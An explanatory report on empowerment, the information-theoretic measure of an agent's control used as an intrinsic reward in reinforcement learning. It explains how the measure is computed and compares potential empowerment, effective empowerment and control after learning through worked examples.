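# Empowerment as an intrinsic objective, and whether it should count control an agent has yet to learn

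## What empowerment measures and how it is calculated

Empowerment measures, in bits, how much an agent can determine its own future. More exactly, it is the most information that the agent's choice of behaviour can carry into its future states from a given starting state. An agent has zero empowerment if it ends up in the same situation whatever it does, and one bit if it can reliably bring about either of two outcomes. Alexander Klyubin, Daniel Polani and Chrystopher Nehaniv of the University of Hertfordshire introduced the measure in 2005. Researchers in reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which agents learn by trial and error to collect reward, now use it as an intrinsic reward, which an agent computes from its own situation and not from an external task.

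Researchers disagree about which control empowerment should count. Some count everything the environment permits, whether or not the agent knows how to do it. Others count only what the agent can do with its current skills, and still others count what it will be able to do once it has learned.

### The loop of acting and sensing

A robot in a room takes a sensor reading and selects an action. The action changes the room, which determines the next reading. *All Else Being Equal Be Empowered* (Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv, 2005) describes this loop with three quantities at each time step: the sensor reading S, the action A, and the state of everything else, R. S depends on R, A depends on S, and the next R depends on the current R and A.

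A working robot has a controller that chooses its actions based on its sensor readings. Empowerment measures how much the robot's actions could affect its later readings if it were free to take any actions, so the calculation leaves out the controller, which cuts the link from reading to action, and keeps the rest of the loop. Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv (2008), in *Keep Your Options Open*, compared this to removing the controller and studying the "empty shell" that remains, which is the agent's body. Much of the later dispute goes back to this step, because it means the controller's skill has no effect on the empowerment value.

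Empowerment counts only effects that the agent can sense. *Empowerment*, the other 2005 paper by Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv, gives the example of a neurosurgeon who notices that a person can make a particular neuron fire. If the person never perceives the result, directly or indirectly, this control adds nothing to their empowerment. Much recent work in reinforcement learning assumes that the agent observes the whole state of its world, so "future reading" and "future state" mean the same thing there.

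### Mutual information and channel capacity

Turning this into a number takes two ideas from information theory, and both rest on entropy, which measures uncertainty. A fair coin toss has an entropy of one bit. A fair draw from 16 cards has four, because it takes four well-chosen yes-or-no questions to settle which card it was. A certain outcome has none. In general,

$$H(S) = -\sum_s p(s)\log_2 p(s).$$

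Mutual information is how much knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another. For an action A and a later state S it is

$$I(A;S) = H(S) - H(S \mid A),$$

where the last term is the uncertainty about the state that remains, on average, for someone who knows the action. The first term is large when the agent's actions lead to many different places, and the second is small when each action has a predictable result. Control needs both. A slot machine produces varied outcomes, but pulling the lever differently does not change the odds, so the mutual information between pull and outcome is zero.

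The mutual information between an agent's actions and the resulting states depends on how often the agent takes each action, and there is no natural choice of frequencies when measuring what an agent could do. *Empowerment for Continuous Agent-Environment Systems* (Jung, Polani and Stone, 2012) shows how weighting all actions equally can mislead. Suppose that 99 of an agent's 100 actions lead to state 1 and the last one leads to state 2. The agent can choose between two outcomes. With equal weights, however, it ends up in state 1 in 99% of cases, so knowing the action removes little uncertainty about the resulting state, and the mutual information is about 0.08 bits. If the agent takes the last action half of the time, the mutual information is one bit.

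Channel capacity gets rid of the dependence. A channel is anything that turns an input into an output with fixed probabilities, such as a noisy telephone line, and its capacity is the largest mutual information between input and output over all ways of choosing the input. For an agent, the input is a sequence of actions, the output is a later state, and the environment plays the part of the telephone line. Empowerment is the capacity of this channel. For n steps, starting from the present state s,

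$$\mathcal{E}_n(s) = \max_{p(a^n)} I(A^n; S_n \mid s),$$

where $A^n$ is the sequence of n actions and $S_n$ the state after the last of them. The 2005 formula left the present state implicit, although its inventors computed the value cell by cell in their examples; Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013), in *Empowerment*, write it in. The number n is the horizon, which sets how far into the future the measure reaches. The agent fixes the whole sequence in advance, which makes this an open-loop measure. Later authors also use closed-loop versions, in which behaviour reacts to what the agent observes on the way.

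In a world without chance, the formula reduces to counting reachable states. The action sequence determines the final state, so H(S | A) is zero, and the maximum comes from making each of the N reachable states equally likely. Empowerment is then log₂ N bits, which is one bit for two states and eight bits for 256. In the first example Klyubin and colleagues worked out, an agent on an infinite grid can step to any of the four neighbouring cells or stay put. After n steps it can be in any of 2n² + 2n + 1 cells, which is 5 cells (2.32 bits) after one step and 61 cells (5.93 bits) after five.

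Adding a box to the grid that the agent cannot move lowers five-step empowerment nearby to as little as 5.86 bits, because the box gets in the agent's way. A box that the agent can push raises it to as much as 7.79 bits, because the agent now controls two positions, its own and the box's. If the sensor reading leaves out the pushable box's position, empowerment returns to 5.93 bits in every cell. The program had no information about what a box was or whether boxes were useful. The differences came from the grid's dynamics and what the agent could perceive.

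Chance lowers the count. Take a two-way switch that fails 10% of the time: when the agent sets it to the left it lands on the left nine times out of ten and on the right otherwise, and likewise the other way round. If the agent uses both settings equally often, the result is a coin toss to anyone who does not know the setting, so H(S) is one bit. For someone who does know it, the remaining uncertainty is

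$$-0.9\log_2 0.9 - 0.1\log_2 0.1 \approx 0.47 \text{ bits}.$$

The difference is about 0.53 bits, and no other mix of settings does better. A failure rate of one in ten has cost nearly half of the control. That looks harsh until one considers that a failure rate of one in two would leave none at all. (At 100% the agent would be back to a full bit, since a switch that always does the opposite is as useful as one that works.)

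Jung and colleagues describe empowerment as the logarithm of the effective number of successor states, so the switch's 0.53 bits correspond to about 1.4 outcomes instead of two. But *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (2026) notes that, strictly, a capacity describes many uses of a channel. Someone who could throw the switch thousands of times could use it to send about 0.53 bits per throw with hardly any errors, while an agent that throws it once gets what it wanted nine times in ten.

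### The Blahut–Arimoto algorithm

In the switch example, symmetry determines the best mix of inputs. In general, one has to search for it, usually with an algorithm that Richard Blahut and Suguru Arimoto published independently in 1972. The algorithm requires a table of the probability of each final state after each action sequence, and works as follows.

1. Give every action sequence the same weight.
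2. With the current weights, compute the average distribution over final states.
3. For each sequence, compute how far its own distribution over final states departs from that average. The yardstick is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, $d_a = \sum_s p(s \mid a)\log_2\frac{p(s \mid a)}{p(s)}$. A high value means that the sequence does something most of the others do not.
4. Take the weighted average of these divergences. This is the current estimate of empowerment. Stop if it has barely moved since the last round.
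5. Otherwise multiply the weight of each sequence by $2^{d_a}$, rescale the weights so that they sum to one, and go back to step 2.

The procedure can be quickly tested on the agent with 100 actions, each of which has a weight of 0.01 in the first round. The odd action has a divergence of log₂ 100, or 6.64 bits, and each of the other 99 has log₂(100/99), or about 0.015. Step 5 multiplies the odd action's weight by 100, which makes it 1, and each of the other weights by 100/99, which makes their total 1. After rescaling, the odd action has half of the weight and the other 99 share the rest. The next estimate is exactly one bit, and further rounds change nothing. Mohamed and Rezende (2015) show in *Variational Information Maximisation for Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning* that one update is always enough in a world without chance. Each sequence ends up with a weight inversely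 proportional to the number of sequences that lead to the same final state. Noisy worlds usually take more rounds.

The table can become impractically large. With N actions and n steps there are Nⁿ sequences, so the grid agent's five actions give 3,125 sequences at five steps and almost ten million at ten. In the version that Jung and colleagues use, the computation in each round grows with the square of that number. The number of states can grow even faster. An agent that sees black-and-white images of 20 by 20 pixels has 2⁴⁰⁰ possible observations, roughly a 1 followed by 120 zeros, and according to Mohamed and Rezende, the algorithm's computation grows with the square of the number of states. An agent in an unfamiliar place also lacks the true transition probabilities needed to fill in the table.

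In a continuous world where positions are exact real numbers and there is no noise, two different actions will nearly always have at least slightly different results, so every state gets the maximum score. Jung and colleagues therefore add a little random noise to the simulated dynamics, which in effect limits the agent's resolution. They estimate the resulting integrals by sampling. Where the agent does not know the transition probabilities, it learns them from experience by Gaussian-process regression, a statistical method that predicts an outcome together with its uncertainty. *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (2026) instead approximates the effect of actions as linear, adds noise to the sensor and applies "water-filling", a standard procedure that divides a fixed budget of control effort among the directions in which the agent has the most effect.

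Both approaches make the calculation feasible, but they make the number of bits depend partly on a noise level that the researcher picked. With less noise, the same body in the same place has more empowerment. The noise level also affects comparisons between states, but less than it affects the absolute figures.

Ji, Lin and colleagues (2026) argue in *Scaling Empowered Agents* that methods like Blahut–Arimoto cannot calculate empowerment exactly in high-dimensional settings. An agent that seeks empowerment has to solve the problem at every state it might reach, and each solution involves both predicting the effects of behaviour and finding the behaviours that give the most control. Researchers instead train neural networks to find a lower bound, a number that the true value is at least as large as. Mohamed and Rezende did this in 2015, and on small worlds where they could still run the exact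 algorithm, the two methods put the highest empowerment in the same places.

### From a measure to a drive

The empowerment calculation maximises over behaviours, but only to score a state. A map of these scores does not by itself determine how an agent acts. Salge and colleagues stress that the distribution over actions that achieves the maximum differs from the one an empowerment-driven agent follows. Such an agent works out how it could affect the world, but need not take any of the actions it considers.

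To get behaviour, one treats the score as a reward and looks for a second policy, a policy being a rule that gives the agent's action in each situation. Ji, Levine and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Empowerment*, write the aim of this policy as

$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t\, \mathcal{E}(s_t)\Big],$$

where γ is a number between 0 and 1 that gives later states less weight. Their illustration is a hiker. At a peak from which many trails lead down, the hiker is in control of where to go next. Choosing a trail and walking down it is exerting that control. A policy with empowerment as its reward climbs to the peak and stays there.

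The usual phrase "empowerment maximisation" is confusing because empowerment at a given state is already a maximum. *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses the phrase to mean training a policy both to approach the capacity and to visit states where the capacity is high.

The second policy can be very simple. In their experiments, Mohamed and Rezende had the agent look one action ahead and take the action with the highest expected empowerment. They put it in a maze that was gradually filling with lava and gave it bricks to lay down. The agent walled off a corridor and survived, although it received no reward for surviving. An agent under lava has no options left, so states that lead there have low empowerment. A one-step rule ignores whatever lies beyond the horizon, and they suggest standard long-term planning methods as an improvement.

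The idea came from biology. Klyubin and colleagues began by observing that evolution gives an organism very little feedback, much of it in the form of death. Populations are too small to have tried every behaviour, and a single wrong action can be fatal. So it would help an organism to have a general guide to which situations are good, which it could apply long before they affected its survival. They wanted this guide to be local, meaning that the individual could evaluate it without global knowledge of the world or an endless record of experience, and universal, meaning that the same formula would apply to any species and any body.

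Their candidates for such a guide were the sugar concentration around a bacterium, the social status of a chimpanzee and the money in a person's bank account, which have in common that more of each means more options. They summarized the resulting advice as "everything else being equal, keep your options open." Players of the board game Othello already had a version of this idea, called mobility, which is to prefer positions that leave more legal moves, other things being equal. Counting moves is too crude for most of life because many actions have the same effect and some have uncertain effects, but channel capacity accounts for both.

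Empowerment appealed to people who build agents because they don't have to write a new reward for each task. Salge, Glackin and Polani (2014), in *Changing the Environment Based on Empowerment as Intrinsic Motivation*, describe this approach as asking what would be a good state to be in instead of what would be a good thing to do. Jung and colleagues found that in several classic control problems, such as balancing a pendulum, empowerment alone drives the system to, or close to, the states that engineers normally specify as the goal.

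The same researchers acknowledge that an agent driven by empowerment will not go to a state that somebody wants if that state is not highly empowered. They also did not design empowerment for exploration. In the 2013 introduction, Salge and colleagues describe it as a way of identifying preferred states "once the local dynamics are known", and they add that high empowerment combined with poor knowledge of the environment is perfectly satisfactory under the model.

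### Which control should count

Empowerment does not describe an agent that is still learning well. In 2005 Klyubin and colleagues wrote that an agent can increase its empowerment by moving to a better part of the world or by changing its sensors and actuators. Practice cannot be a third way, because the maximisation already assumes the best possible choice of actions. An agent that learns to pick a lock therefore gains no empowerment, since the calculation already counted the lock as one it could open.

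Recent work therefore distinguishes two quantities. Potential empowerment is empowerment maximised over every policy in the permitted class, whether or not the agent has learned it. Effective empowerment is the mutual information between skill and future state that the agent's present skills achieve, where a skill is one policy from a labelled set that the agent picks by its label and follows for a while. Ji and colleagues define potential empowerment as the highest effective empowerment that any set of skills could reach from the state in question, so the effective figure can equal the potential one but never exceed it. (What the agent believes about its control is a further matter; *Active Inference* (2026) separates control under the true dynamics from control under the dynamics that the agent believes in.)

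*Variational Intrinsic Control* (Gregor, Rezende and Wierstra, 2016) argues that an agent should aim for the states where it expects to have the most control after learning. It rejects choosing states by what is possible there, because a possibility is of no use to an agent that cannot learn how to achieve it. It also rejects choosing them by the agent's current abilities. The literature has no settled name for this third quantity, so this report calls it "control after learning", meaning the effective empowerment that an agent can expect at a state after a stated amount of experience.

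An example invented for this report shows how much the three can differ. An agent stands in a hallway with three doors. Room A offers 4 outcomes, and the agent has mastered all of them. Room B offers 16. The agent can currently distinguish and reach only 2 of them, but with practice it would manage all 16. Room C offers 256 outcomes behind a lock with a fixed code. There are far too many codes to try, a wrong attempt gives no hint, and nothing else reveals the right one, so the agent will never find it. The example assumes that the right actions always work, so each figure is the logarithm of a count.

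| | Potential empowerment | Effective empowerment now | Control after learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Room A | 2 bits | 2 bits | 2 bits |
| Room B | 4 bits | 1 bit | 4 bits |
| Room C | 8 bits | 0 bits | 0 bits |
| Order, best first | C, B, A | A, B, C | B, A, C |

The 8 bits for Room C may look like a mistake. Some sequence of key presses is the right code, however, and the maximisation ranges over all sequences, including the 256 that begin with the right code and then go on to different outcomes. Nothing in the definition requires the agent to know which sequences these are. (Leaving the lock shut is strictly a 257th outcome, which would add less than a hundredth of a bit.)

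An agent that seeks potential empowerment walks into Room C and stays in front of a lock that it will never open. An agent that seeks effective empowerment settles in Room A and never gets the practice that would have given it four times as many outcomes in Room B. Only an agent that seeks the control it would have after learning goes to Room B.

As stated, the example favors the third view because it ignores the time and effort practice takes and stipulates which room the agent can learn to use. An agent in the hallway would not know this. Rooms B and C might look much alike to it, as places where it can do little now but may be able to do more later.

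## The view that empowerment should count all the control the environment permits

The agent in the hallway gains no potential empowerment by practising in Room B. The room's potential empowerment is four bits when the agent arrives, and it is still four bits after the agent has mastered all sixteen outcomes. On the view that empowerment should count everything the environment permits, this is the right result, because the outcomes a room permits don't depend on what the agent has learned, just as a crossroads has the same number of exits whether or not a traveller knows the area.

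The wording of the early work supports this reading. *Why collective behaviours self-organise to criticality* (2024) repeats the earlier literature's statement that an agent "will only calculate how it could affect the world". "Could" covers things the agent has never done and may not yet know how to do.

Potential empowerment also stays fixed while the agent trains, because it doesn't depend on the agent's skill. Gregor and colleagues reject it as a goal, but their own algorithm had the main practical difficulty of the alternative. Its reward depended on the agent's present skills, so it was noisy and kept changing as the agent learned, and they suspected that this made the policy hard to train. With neural networks, they succeeded only by alternating between training the policy with the reward fixed and updating the reward with the policy fixed. Potential empowerment also doesn't give a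 place a lower score merely because the agent has just arrived and is still unskilled there.

Finally, judging how skilled an agent is requires knowing how much control the environment permits, regardless of skill. An agent with one bit of control in Room B falls three bits short because the room permits four. A designer choosing between two robot arms likewise wants to know what each arm makes possible, regardless of which has had more training. *The Geometry of Empowerment*, by Ji and colleagues, describes a learned set of skills as a probe of potential empowerment, since if the skills lead to clearly different futures, the state must permit at least that much control.

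### Skill, preference and belief

The distinction between potential and achieved control goes back to Capdepuy's (2011) doctoral thesis at the University of Hertfordshire, *Informational Principles of Perception-Action Loops and Collective Behaviours*. The thesis separated potential empowerment from actualised empowerment, the control that a specific policy realises. Ji and colleagues adopted the distinction and renamed the second quantity effective empowerment.

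An agent can fall short of its potential for reasons other than lack of skill. *Active Inference* borrows Polani's example of a footballer with the ball, who has a lot of potential control over where it goes next. In front of an open goal, the wish to score leaves only one option, so the player's "actual empowerment" is small even though the player is no less able. A measure of what agents do confuses what they can do with what they want, while potential empowerment separates the two.

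*Active Inference* also distinguishes objective empowerment, the capacity under the environment's true dynamics, from subjective empowerment, the capacity under the dynamics the agent believes in. An agent that wrongly thinks a door is locked has less subjective than objective empowerment, while one that wrongly thinks it can fly has more. Researchers usually know the true dynamics of a small simulation, but usually not those of a large environment. Ideally, they would measure what the agent can actually do, which the paper calls "true empowerment", but they have no operational definition of it.

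The paper's own experiment shows that objective empowerment is not fully immune to the agent's ignorance. An agent in a T-shaped maze can go left, go right or look at a cue. One arm holds cheese and the other gives a shock, with even odds, and the cue reveals which is which. Once the agent enters an arm, it cannot leave and observes the same thing for ever, whatever it does. The researchers gave the agent correct beliefs about the dynamics, so objective and subjective empowerment coincide. Empowerment is one bit at the start, because left and right both give even odds of cheese or shock and therefore count as a single action. After the agent sees the cue, all three actions have different and predictable results, so empowerment rises to log₂ 3, or about 1.58 bits, and it falls to zero once the agent enters an arm.

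Between the first figure and the second, the agent learned where the cheese was, but the maze stayed the same. Someone who knew the cheese's location from the start would also have given the starting position 1.58 bits. So potential empowerment is independent of what the agent knows only if "the present state" means the actual state of the world, including the parts the agent can't see. If it means the agent's information about the world, seeing a cue can raise the score.

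### Fixed plans and reactions

The number of bits of control an environment permits depends on the class of behaviours considered. Abel, Bowling and colleagues (2025), in *Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment*, make this explicit by defining empowerment as a maximum over a stated set of agents, Λ. In the original definition, Λ contains only agents that fix their whole sequence of actions in advance. Capdepuy allowed agents that respond to what they observe. *A Bellman Optimality Equation for Plasticity* (2026) describes Λ as an agent architecture, which suggests that the set could be much narrower, containing only agents with a certain memory, for example, or only those that a given neural network can represent. If Λ contains a single agent, there is nothing to maximise over, and the formula gives the information that this agent transmits. Much of the disagreement about which control to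 count is therefore about which agents to include in Λ.

Gregor and colleagues built a "dangerous" grid world to show how much the choice matters. A narrow corridor in the top left leads into an open square whose cells form a checkerboard. The only valid moves are left and right on cells of one colour, and up and down on cells of the other. Any other action, including standing still, sends the agent to the top-left corner, where it has only a small chance of escaping at each step. Valid moves sometimes fail, leaving the agent where it was.

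An agent that observes its position can roam the square safely because it always knows which moves are valid, but if it commits to a sequence in advance, a single failed move leaves it on the wrong colour for the rest of the plan. Suppose, for illustration, that valid moves fail one time in five. The first action is safe, but each later action is safe only if the one before it worked, so even the best six-step plan finishes safely with a probability of only 0.8⁵, or about 33%. Most plans that begin in the square therefore end in the same corner, so the agent's final position doesn't reveal which of them it chose.

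Open-loop empowerment is therefore higher in the corridor. Gregor and colleagues computed it exactly, with the Blahut–Arimoto algorithm, for horizons of one to six steps. It was low in the square and fell further as the horizon grew, so an agent guided by it would stay in the corridor. Closed-loop empowerment is higher in the middle of the square, where, according to the paper, it grows quadratically with the length of the behaviour. That growth fits a count of reachable cells better than a count of bits. In their experiment, a closed-loop agent learned skills that took it to different parts of the square.

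They concede that the example may look contrived, but answer that city traffic works in much the same way. A driver who decided every turn of the wheel before setting off would crash, yet it would be odd to conclude that drivers have no control over where they go.

The researchers also trained both kinds of agent in ordinary grids where the environment pushed the agent in a random direction after every step. The open-loop agent's network received only the starting and final states, so it could not correct for the pushes. The table gives the effective number of states each agent could reach.

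| Grid | Steps | Open-loop | Closed-loop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open, size 6 | 6 | 2.7 | 5.8 |
| Open, size 6 | 12 | 2.8 | 6.7 |
| Open, size 10 | 10 | 3.7 | 12.6 |
| Open, size 10 | 20 | 4.1 | 15.1 |
| Four rooms, size 9 | 9 | 2.4 | 8.4 |
| Four rooms, size 15 | 15 | 3.3 | 19.0 |
| Four rooms, size 25 | 25 | 4.7 | 45.9 |

In the largest grid, the two values are 2.2 and 5.5 bits. These figures are effective empowerment, since they describe what trained agents achieved, and a better-trained open-loop agent might have done somewhat better. But the ratio between the columns grows from about two in the smallest grid to nearly ten in the largest, which is consistent with uncorrected pushes adding up.

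### Measuring the control of an agent that reacts

Once an agent reacts to what it observes, ordinary mutual information no longer measures control. If a person opens an umbrella whenever it rains, and it rains half of the time, the mutual information between the umbrella and the weather is one bit, even though the person has no influence on the weather.

Directed information, which the information theorist James Massey introduced in 1990, solves this problem by respecting the order of events. For n steps it is

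$$I(A_{1:n} \to S_{1:n}) = \sum_{t=1}^{n} I(A_{1:t};\, S_t \mid S_{1:t-1}).$$

Each term measures how much the actions so far reveal about the next state, given all the earlier states. The earlier states already include the rain, so the umbrella adds nothing, and the directed information from umbrella to weather is zero. Abel and colleagues restate a conservation law under which the total mutual information between actions and states equals the sum of the directed information in each direction. In the umbrella case, the whole bit flows from the weather to the person. An open-loop agent ignores the states along the way, so the directed information from states to actions is zero, which is why the original definition could use mutual information.

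Capdepuy used directed information to bring feedback into the theory of empowerment, and *A Unified Bellman Equation for Causal Information and Value* (2017) derived a recursion that expresses directed information at one step in terms of its value at the next. In *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power*, empowerment is the largest directed information from the actions to the whole sequence of states. This version is never lower than the open-loop one, because the behaviours it maximises over include fixed plans and the sequence includes the final state.

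Empowerment can also be much higher if the output is the agent's path instead of its final cell. On the infinite grid from the first section, an agent with five actions and five steps can finish in any of 61 cells, which gives 5.93 bits. Each of its 3,125 action sequences traces a different path, so counting paths gives 11.6 bits. The increase comes entirely from treating different routes to the same cell as different outcomes. Feedback adds nothing here, because the grid has no chance events to react to.

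Tiomkin, Salge and Polani (2025), in *Process empowerment for robust intrinsic motivation*, let the agent react but keep the final state as the outcome. They define process empowerment as

$$\mathcal{E}_{PR}(s_0) = \max_{\pi}\; I(S_{T+1};\, S_{1:T}, A_{0:T} \mid s_0),$$

where the maximum is over policies that may take account of every state and action so far. To calculate it, they extended the Blahut–Arimoto algorithm. In place of a single list of weights for action sequences, their version has a separate policy for every time step and updates the policies repeatedly until the values settle.

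They tested the measure on a "Windy Bridge" map, which has a narrow strip of land on the left, a bridge three steps long with water on either side, and open ground on the right. An agent that falls into the water can no longer affect anything. The wind sometimes replaces the agent's move with a step to a random neighbouring cell. Open-loop empowerment is moderate on the left bank, dips towards the middle of the bridge and recovers on the far side. An agent that always moves towards higher open-loop empowerment therefore never crosses, even though it could do far more on the other side. Process empowerment rises all the way across, because it is calculated over policies that can correct for the wind. The two measures are equal without wind. As the wind gets stronger, both fall and the gap widens.

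Process empowerment has a flaw, which Tiomkin and colleagues acknowledge. The formula includes the intermediate states among its inputs, so it counts their influence as well as that of the agent's actions. For example, an agent that can only watch a coin land and stay where it fell has one bit of process empowerment, because the coin's final state depends entirely on how it fell, which is one of the intermediate states. The researchers explain that a variant could leave out the contribution of the process itself, but that the version they chose suits their algorithm. On the bridge, the measure corrects an error that would have kept the agent on the wrong bank, but its absolute values in noisy worlds need more caution because some of the bits may come from the noise.

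### Potential empowerment as a radius

The most exact support for treating potential empowerment as a property of the state is a theorem by Ji and colleagues. They measure the future state at a random time instead of after a fixed number of steps. After each step the clock runs on with probability γ, so a γ of 0.5 looks one step ahead on average and a γ of 0.95 looks 19 steps ahead. Every policy, started in state s, then gives one probability distribution over where the agent will be when the clock stops. Call the set of all these distributions P(s). The theorem states that

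$$\mathcal{E}_{pot}(s) = \min_{q}\; \max_{p \in P(s)} D_{KL}(p \,\|\, q),$$

where $D_{KL}$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the same yardstick that appears in step 3 of the Blahut–Arimoto algorithm.

The formula resembles a familiar problem in geometry, which is to draw the smallest circle that encloses a set of points. One looks for a centre whose distance to the farthest point is as small as possible, and that distance is the radius. Here the points are distributions over future states, the centre q is another such distribution, and the radius is the potential empowerment. (The comparison is loose, since the divergence from p to q generally differs from that from q to p.)

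The unreliable switch from the first section makes a convenient check. Its two settings give the distributions (0.9, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.9). The centre is (0.5, 0.5), and the divergence of either setting from it is

$$0.9\log_2 1.8 + 0.1\log_2 0.2 \approx 0.53 \text{ bits},$$

which is the capacity found earlier.

The proof starts from the known result that a channel's capacity equals the smallest achievable worst-case divergence from a central distribution. Ji and colleagues apply this to a channel whose input is a choice of distribution from P(s) and whose output is the future state. They then show that the centre is the agent's average distribution over future states when it picks among the optimal skills with the optimal frequencies. Each skill in use has a divergence from the centre exactly equal to the capacity, because if one were closer, the average divergence would be less than the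 capacity. The skills are also at the corners of P(s), because any distribution between two others is nearer to the centre than the farther of the two.

The right-hand side of the theorem depends on the starting state, the dynamics, γ and the class of policies, but not on what an agent has learned or how it was trained. Given γ and the class of policies, potential empowerment is therefore a property of a state.

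It is hard to calculate, however, because P(s) can have as many corners as there are ways of assigning an action to every state. A five-by-five grid with five actions allows 5²⁵ of these, or about 3 × 10¹⁷. Ji and colleagues found a sample of the corners by solving for the best behaviour under each of 500 randomly chosen rewards, then ran Blahut–Arimoto on the sample. The result is a lower bound that gets tighter as the sample grows.

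In an empty grid, the middle cell has the highest potential empowerment. A second experiment shows that how central a state is can also depend on what the agent is carrying. The agent starts at the bottom of a corridor with a key at the top, and it can't enter large parts of the map without the key. The same cell is therefore less central when the agent doesn't have the key, because fewer futures are open from there. The researchers used the known dynamics to calculate potential empowerment for every state, counting positions with and without the key as different states. They then trained a policy by ordinary reinforcement learning with these values as its reward. The agent walked up the corridor, picked up the key and went to the middle of the map, although it received no separate reward for picking up the key.

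Ji and colleagues also connect empowerment with bottlenecks, such as the doorway between two rooms. They consider an agent that repeatedly tries to reach an outcome from the same starting state, either choosing a skill at random on each attempt or committing to one. In Room B, an agent that has mastered all 16 outcomes would need 16 attempts on average if it chose at random, and one if it used the right skill. The logarithm of this 16-fold saving is four bits, which is the room's empowerment. They prove that potential empowerment always equals the average logarithmic saving under the best set of skills. This suggests that commitment should help a lot at a doorway, since an agent that keeps switching between left and right takes a long time to get far into either room.

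They illustrated this on an eight-by-eight grid divided by a wall with a gap. With γ at 0.5, potential empowerment was high both at the gap and in the middle of each side, but with γ at 0.95 it was concentrated around the gap. The researchers label their result about savings "bottleneck states are high potential empowerment states", which is somewhat stronger than what they prove. The equation holds at every state and does not rank doorways above other places, so support for that ranking comes from the experiment. The experiment also shows that the best place to stand depends on γ, and nothing in the environment determines how far ahead an agent should look.

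### Small graphs with odd verdicts

The choice of horizon causes worse problems in some very small worlds. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, constructed graphs in which the original measure gives counterintuitive answers. In one of them, a state's empowerment depends on whether the number of steps is odd or even. A hub with two spokes is enough to produce this effect. An agent starting at the hub can move to either of two cells, and must then return to the hub. After an odd number of steps it can be in either cell, so its empowerment is one bit, but after an even number it can only be at the hub, so its empowerment is zero. A longer horizon doesn't help, because the value keeps alternating.

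Their other example compares two states that have the same empowerment at every horizon, although one offers more control. In a minimal version, an agent passes through one of two black cells and ends up in one of two red ones. In the first world, each black cell leads only to the red cell on the same side. In the second, the agent can go from either black cell to either red one. In both worlds the agent can reach two cells after one step and two after two steps, so empowerment is the same in both. But if there is a reward in the left black cell and another in the right red cell, the agent can collect both only in the second world.

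Turner and colleagues suggest measuring the capacity from actions to whole state trajectories. This distinguishes the two worlds with red and black cells, since the first allows two trajectories and the second four, giving scores of one bit and two bits. It also stops the alternation at the hub, where the capacity now rises by one bit with every second step. *Goal Revelation* uses a definition of this form. The random stopping time that Ji and colleagues use only partly fixes the problem. At the hub it gives γ/(1+γ) bits, which approaches half a bit as γ approaches one. But the worlds with the red and black cells still tie, because the measure covers only a single moment, and at any given moment both worlds offer the same two possibilities.

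Counting trajectories has a drawback, since most of the additional outcomes in the infinite grid are detours. Two routes to the same cell should count as different outcomes only if something that matters happens on the way. Counting trajectories seems necessary in the example of the red and black cells only because that example puts a reward on the route. The dynamics alone can't settle what matters, which is awkward for a measure whose appeal is that it needs nothing else. Turner and colleagues themselves prefer a different measure, POWER, which averages how well an agent could do over many possible rewards.

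### Control that the agent could never learn to use

Potential empowerment still ranks Room C first after these repairs. The repairs also don't address the objection by Gregor and colleagues that control is useless to an agent that can't learn it.

Turner and colleagues raise a similar case against their own measure. They point out that some policy has the reader of their paper pick the winning lottery ticket, although few people would say the reader is able to win. In their formal version, an agent has 10^(10^10) actions and can go left or right. On the left, half of the actions lead to one outcome and half to another. On the right, one action leads to a third outcome, another leads to a fourth, and all the rest lead to a fifth. One-step potential empowerment is one bit on the left and log₂ 3, or about 1.58 bits, on the right. An agent that learns by trying actions at random will soon master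 both outcomes on the left, but on the right it will almost certainly find only the fifth outcome in any reasonable amount of time.

A defender of potential empowerment can reply that calculating the eight bits of Room C exactly requires a table of what every action sequence leads to, and that this table contains the right code. An agent that can work out its own potential empowerment therefore already knows how to open the lock. The early work on empowerment generally assumed such an agent. Capdepuy notes that the calculations need an accurate probabilistic model of the agent's interaction with its environment, and proposes heuristics for acquiring one. For an agent with this model, the only difference between what is possible and what it can do is the effort of looking up the right actions.

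The objection applies when the score is computed outside the agent. In the key experiment, the researchers computed the values from dynamics they knew and gave them to the agent as a reward, without giving it the model. This did no harm, because an agent that wanders will eventually find a key. If they had put Room C on the map, they would have rewarded the agent for standing in front of a lock it could not open.

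The defender could instead treat the code as a hidden part of the state, like the position of the cheese in the T-maze. With a million equally likely codes and time for one attempt, any sequence of key presses has a one-in-a-million chance of opening the door. The capacity drops from eight bits to eight millionths of a bit, and Room C falls to the bottom of the ranking, where it seems to belong. But this score depends on what the agent knows. If someone told the agent the code, the score would rise to eight bits, although the room would be the same. Potential empowerment therefore can't both leave out the lock and be independent of the agent's ignorance. And if the permitted policies may also experiment and remember what they find, over a horizon long enough for the agent to benefit, then the calculation already includes control that the agent would first have to learn.

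## The view that empowerment should count what the agent can do now

If the score counts only what the agent can already do, Room C drops to the bottom of the ranking because the agent doesn't know the code. Nobody has to decide whether the code belongs to the state, or how long the agent may experiment. Such a score matches one everyday sense of ability, in which a pianist's repertoire includes only the pieces the pianist can play, not every sequence of keys the piano allows.

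An agent that has to act now can use only behaviour it has mastered. Gregor and colleagues accept this, since they want an empowered agent to have options that it "knows how to use". They object only to using present ability to guide where the agent should go.

*Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (2024) argues for effective empowerment by name because researchers can also measure it from behaviour. The paper trains an assistant to increase a person's control under the person's current policy, using samples of what the two actually do. To estimate the highest control that any policy could achieve, the researchers would need samples from more capable policies, which they don't have. Effective empowerment is also well defined whatever the agent is pursuing, because it is a statistic of actions and what follows them.

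Effective empowerment also doesn't require predicting what the agent will learn. An observer can check today whether an agent has one bit of control in Room B by letting it try. A claim that the agent will have four bits after a month of practice depends on how fast it learns, and an observer can't check that claim until the month is over.

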